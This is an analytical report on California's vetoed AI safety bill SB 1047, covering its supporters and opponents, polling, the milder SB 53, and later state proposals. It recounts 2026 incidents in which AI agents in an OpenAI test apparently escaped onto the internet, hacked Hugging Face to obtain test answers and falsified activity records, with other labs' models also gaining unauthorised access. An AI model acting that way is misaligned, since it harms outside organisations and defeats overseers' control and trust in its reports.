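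The second claim is more valuable because people who build and test these models are in a good position to judge whether the science was too young for the bill's duties, as critics such as Lofgren had said. The statement is weaker on the danger itself because, like the professors' letter, it gives no probabilities. The signatories were self-selected from workforces of many thousands, and they stood to gain from the bill's whistleblower protections. Signing also carried some risk for current staff of companies that opposed the bill.

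Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders on 23 August, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They said that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, had suffered a major security breach despite claiming strict controls, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. OpenAI had also told departing staff to give up their right to criticise it or lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused and gave up his equity, which suggests that money was not his motive.

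William Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. Their examples support the professors' claim that companies break voluntary promises and explain why the two men wanted the bill's whistleblower protection, but they can't show that truly dangerous systems were coming. Saunders and Kokotajlo also noted that OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act and had stayed.

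Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had also worked at OpenAI, supported the bill too, but without a grievance against the company. He writes in his post *In Support of SB 1047* that OpenAI never offered him equity or asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He lists Musk among the bill's supporters, "for whatever that's worth".

The companies themselves disagreed about the bill. OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, and Google and Meta also sent letters against the bill. Anthropic wrote after the August amendments that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but stopped short of endorsing it. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes the letter's next sentence, "we are not certain of this", and its reference to parts that still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". *Landmark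 bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reports that Anthropic had asked for changes and got several of them. Anthropic expected to be able to comply, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called other companies' threats to leave California "just theater".

This split counts against the regulatory capture theory that the biggest developers wanted the bill in order to burden smaller rivals. The bill's terms also count against a narrower version, that Anthropic and xAI hoped to slow down OpenAI, an older company. All three would have had the same duties, and the fixed costs of audits and security weigh more heavily on a smaller company. Anthropic did influence the text, mostly in ways that eased the requirements for every developer the bill covered.

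Many start-ups believed that the bill threatened them. More than 130 founders signed a letter with the start-up investor Y Combinator saying that its vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Other start-ups, including Notion and Imbue, sided with the bill's sponsors. The American Prospect reported that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which both claimed to speak for small companies, had invested in OpenAI. None of this proves that the bill was good, because companies also oppose bad laws.

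### The polls

In their release on the day of the veto, the sponsors counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind SB 1047. The figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned. The pollster interviewed 800 likely voters from 18 to 22 May and described to them a proposal that would require California companies to test the most powerful AI systems before release. If the tests showed that someone could use a system to do catastrophic damage, for instance by making a bioweapon or cutting off electricity, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the Attorney General could hold it accountable if it didn't.

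That description gives little reason to oppose the bill. It mentions no costs or critics, and it uses the word "reasonable" in both sentences about what companies must do. It also omits the new state agency and the perjury penalty that the bill then contained. In September, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) asked 1,136 registered voters across the United States about the bill in nearly the same words, and 78 per cent supported it and 12 per cent opposed it.

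YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option, and 80 per cent said sign while 20 per cent said reject. The share in favour rose by two points and the share against by eight, so most of the undecided seem to have leaned towards a veto once they had to choose. Economic Security Project Action, which paid for the poll, put the 80 per cent in the headline of its release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

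The opponents' poll was worse, because respondents read no argument for the bill before answering. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that the firm Bold Decision questioned 1,005 likely voters from 9 to 12 August, and that 46 per cent opposed the bill and 28 per cent supported it. Respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is more than half the number of jobs the state has. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small start-ups could face fines in the "tens of millions of dollars" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and finally that companies might leave and take jobs with them.

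The first of these claims had some basis, because the bill proposed a new state office at the time. The claim about start-ups was badly misleading, because a company would have had to spend $200 million on computing for a single model to face a first fine of $20 million. The California Chamber of Commerce, which promoted the poll, told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's language. Wiener called the survey a "push poll". Strictly, that term means campaigning disguised as a survey, and this was a real survey with a loaded question.

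Ball had criticised the supporters' polls, and in September he and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours strong regulation, wrote a fairer question. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full wording. The question described the bill's protocols, audits and compliance certificates, its new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source models, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Among 1,018 likely California voters, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported it.

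| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Supporters' only | 77% | Not published |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt), 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Opponents' only | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | Supporters' only | 78% | 12% |
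| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides' | 62% | 25% |

Nearly all of the 49-point gap between the first two polls must come from their questions. The margins of error, between three and four points, are too small for chance to explain it. Changes to the bill over the summer can't explain it either, because AIPI found 65 per cent support with its own wording in early August, around the time Bold Decision found 28 per cent.

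The joint poll is the best of these, and it also shows that support fell as respondents heard more about the bill. After hearing more arguments from each side, 54 per cent agreed with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. When the pollsters added the names of prominent people and groups, including Musk, Hinton and SEIU for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48 to 33. The supporters' lead had shrunk from an initial 37 points to 15. That question included arguments as well as names, so it can't isolate the effect of the endorsements, but it gives no sign that they won voters over.

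Wording affected answers about who should regulate AI just as much. Bold Decision's respondents preferred federal policy to state policy by 51 per cent to 25. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 per cent wanted to leave it to the federal government.

Few voters probably knew much about SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them. In Bold Decision's survey, 87 per cent had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but they could have done so without knowing what a covered model is. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports the public's views on amendments that hardly anyone outside the industry had read. Such answers show how people react to a short description, but not whether they had weighed the bill's details or would have held a veto against Newsom at the next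 election.

The polls are better evidence for a more general claim, that Californians want the government to make AI companies test their most powerful systems. A year after the veto, a Carnegie Endowment survey (2025) unconnected to the campaign also found that most Californians put safety ahead of innovation and thought the government should require such tests, along with a detailed plan for preventing harm. Legislators could meet that demand with SB 1047 or with a number of weaker laws.

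## Events after the veto as a test of the supporters' claims

Three of the claims that Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell made in August 2024 can now be compared with events. They wrote that rejecting the bill's measures would look more mistaken "within a year", that catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", and that the public could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments. Even if all three claims were correct, SB 1047 might have done little to reduce the danger, or might have cost more than the four expected.

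### The first year

Developers' own findings became more worrying within a year of the veto. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July, although it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice that much. Both companies had put their 2024 models in a lower category of risk.

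After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the most advanced models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the bill's best-known academic critic. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. According to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, the experts found that models' ability to reason had "rapidly improved" since the veto, and warned of "potentially irreversible harms". In a passage quoted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, they also wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their March draft, and that companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps". Li's role makes it hard to dismiss the report as the work of SB 1047's supporters. But the report is not fully independent of the developers, whose findings it partly relied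 on, and it did not endorse any particular bill.

So the professors were right about where the evidence was heading, but California's leaders didn't treat the veto as a mistake. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a much milder law that Wiener had written with the working group's advice in mind. The Assembly had passed it 57–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

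SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. When Newsom signed it, those developers were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

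SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and legislators cut other measures in the last weeks before the vote, as listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They removed the outside audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In CalMatters's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that they could not say who had asked for individual changes.

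Part of the old coalition backed SB 53 anyway. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it with the Secure AI Project, and SEIU and Stuart Russell supported it. The companies were divided again. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked that any company following federal or international rules be treated as complying with California's. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fund to resist AI regulation.

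### The incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that agents falsified some of their activity records. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations. By November the governor's office had counted "dozens" of incidents in which models had left their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

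These events support the professors' second claim better than the findings of 2025 do, because they happened outside the laboratory. The letter had specifically warned about agents that act without human direction, and less than two years later such agents were attacking real companies. Critics who had called this kind of risk "science fiction" or "hypothetical" were wrong.

However, the professors had claimed only "a real possibility" that the risks would emerge within years, which is easy to get right. None of the incidents is known to have caused mass casualties or damage near $500 million, so none was a "critical harm" as SB 1047 defined it. They also provide little evidence about the risk from biological weapons, which is still assessed mostly through companies' tests.

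Wiener told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He was running for Congress at the time, with financial support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and had an interest in being proved right. His statement is fair to critics who had dismissed the danger, but less fair to those who accepted that it might be real and thought SB 1047 was the wrong way to deal with it.

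Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had written to Newsom against the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna said regulation belonged at the federal level. He wanted a federal AI Safety Institute to oversee reinforcement learning, a training method he blamed for the OpenAI incident. Federal regulation would cover the whole country, which a California law could not. But Lofgren had said after the veto that Congress was acting, and two years later the United States still had no comprehensive AI law. Most of the other signers declined to comment or did not reply.

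### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires a report when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and this leads to death or injury, when a loss of control leads to death or injury, or when a catastrophic risk results in actual harm. Based on what is publicly known, the hack met none of these conditions.

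A model's deception can also be reportable before anyone is hurt, if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit such deception, although Mission Local describes it as exempting all evaluations. OpenAI was testing cybersecurity rather than deception, so the falsified records might have qualified. The state's finding is still defensible, because it could reasonably decide that the records did not show a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but the text of the law did not require that finding.

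### Would SB 1047 have covered the incident?

Wiener said he believed it would have, because the bill had "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. The final text mostly supports him, though there is one serious doubt.

SB 1047 would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, under California's usual rule for new laws. Its reporting duty would have started then, since the bill set no later date. The duty to hire auditors and the largest fines would have applied from January 2026. All of these provisions would have been in force by June 2026.

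OpenAI's agents probably ran on a covered model. The company does not routinely publish its training figures, but a leading model of 2026 would very likely have passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million. The bill would still have applied when a developer connected such a model to other software to build an agent. It defined the combination as a "covered model derivative", and the duty to report extended to any derivative that the developer controlled.

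The hack also looks like the kind of event the bill listed as a safety incident. The list included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and OpenAI had asked its agents to take a test, not to attack another company. The list also included a critical failure of technical controls.

The hack's link to critical harm is uncertain, which matters because an event counted as a safety incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of such harm. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure under the bill, which reserved that term for systems whose loss would seriously damage the state's security, economy or health. However, critical harm also included large-scale damage from autonomous crime, and Wiener could argue that hundreds of agents breaking into a company's servers made such damage more likely. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the hack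 only revealed an existing risk.

New York's 2025 bill was worded more clearly. It required a report if an incident provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would plainly include an event that only revealed the danger. A court might have disagreed with Wiener's reading of SB 1047, but his reading is still the more natural one, because the bill could hardly have been meant to ignore uncontrolled agents until they did $500 million of damage.

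If the incident did count, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. SB 53 allows 15 days. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so it and the Attorney General might have disagreed about when the 72 hours began. A late report would also have been hard to punish, because the Attorney General could mostly only have asked a court for an order unless the delay itself caused harm or an imminent threat.

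### Would it have made the incident less likely?

Requiring a developer to report a hack does not prevent the hack. SB 1047 also banned using an unreasonably risky model and required developers to assess a model's dangers before using it, but both rules exempted "reasonable evaluation", so they probably would not have stopped OpenAI from running the internal test from which the agents escaped.

The duties that began before training, including the safety protocol and the shutdown capability, would have applied during testing. A good protocol might have led to tighter containment or a shutdown after the warning signs in May, but a weak one might have changed nothing. The first audit might not have been finished by June.

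Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, made the case cautiously. He told Mission Local that with SB 1047 the state "could have started to work around" mandatory audits and measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. The estimate is plausible, given what Newsom proposed in 2026, but it doesn't show that the bill would have prevented an attack.

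SB 1047 also would not have dealt with every dangerous model. Wiener himself said "the genie is out of the bottle", since anyone can download and alter a large number of open models, many of them from overseas.

### Voluntary commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards in 2025, when no California law required it, which counts against the strongest version of the professors' third claim.

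The OpenAI incident shows the limits of this. The company itself disclosed the hack and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But it limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, though it had noticed problems in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. The public learned a good deal from their report, but not whether OpenAI had been careless.

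Commitments were no longer purely voluntary by then, because SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published plans since January 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The incidents are therefore evidence against relying on promises combined with a light law. This makes the professors' case somewhat stronger, though it doesn't show that SB 1047's additional rules would have been enough.

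OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the hack they called on the state to strengthen SB 53. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, compared with around 120 who had signed a letter supporting SB 1047 in 2024. The letters had different aims, so the comparison is only a rough sign of how opinion had moved.

### California returns to the vetoed ideas

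On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law on outside evaluators, emergency shutdown and the reporting of loss-of-control incidents. Some of these ideas came from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*).

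The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) has the fullest list of its proposals. In the table, a dash means the official summaries do not cover the subject.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
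|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly outside audit from 2026 | None required | Recognised verifiers and registered auditors, but no general duty to use them | Mandatory independent testing by licensed auditors, whom the state might assign |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None | – | Developer must show it can shut a model down; state could order it in an emergency |
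| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | – | Within 48 hours for critical incidents; more kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who handle critical safety risks | – | Contractors and former employees added |
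| Liability | Damages, and fines of up to 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for later violations | Fines of up to $1 million; no new liability for harm | – | – |

The recommendations are stricter than SB 1047 on audits and shutdown. In 2024 the professors cited the bill's reliance on companies' own assessments as a point in its favour. Two years later Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

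The proposal to let the state assign auditors would also correct a weakness in SB 1047, which would have had companies choose and hire their own. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they keep getting work.

Another proposal would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. SB 1047 required a developer's protocol to address the possibility that a model could help create another dangerous model, but it gave the state no power to set a cap. The new report does not recommend imposing a cap yet, but the campaign group AI Special Session, on its page *Newsom*, wants one immediately.

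Members of the SB 1047 coalition did not all back the same successor bills. In April 2025 Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and 17 others signed a letter supporting SB 813 (Fathom, 2025). The early version they endorsed was "entirely voluntary" and offered certain legal protections to developers who took part. This is in tension with their warning about voluntary commitments, although outside experts would have set the standards. Perhaps they thought a voluntary scheme was the best they could get after the veto. No similar letter from the four supporting AB 1405 has come to light.

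Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project welcomed the November recommendations, and Anthropic said it was encouraged by their attention to independent evaluation. The supporters Newsroom America quotes include none of SB 1047's three original sponsors, but its article draws on the governor's press releases and does not list every supporter.

Newsom's office doesn't accept that the veto was a mistake. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Newsom is widely expected to run for president, so he may have changed his position as much because of public alarm as because of a new view of SB 1047.

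Newsom had not called a special session of the legislature by the start of December. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he said on 23 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that on 1 December he said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills that four legislators had drafted. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January.

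### The costs remain untested

The events of 2026 provide much less evidence about what SB 1047 would have cost. The professors expected the burden to be small partly because large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures. The more fully the companies were keeping those promises, the less the bill would have cost them and the less safety it would have added.

SB 53 is a poor test of the claims about SB 1047, because it lacks that bill's audits, shutdown requirement and larger fines. OpenAI's call for a stronger law and Anthropic's favourable comments on evaluation suggest that big developers can tolerate more regulation. But OpenAI also had reason to seem cooperative, because the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was investigating the hack and sued the company over it in November. Neither company's position shows how SB 1047 would have affected universities or start-ups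 that rely on open models. If a Californian developer had stopped releasing such models because of the bill, some users would have switched to foreign ones, which would have harmed the state and done little for safety.
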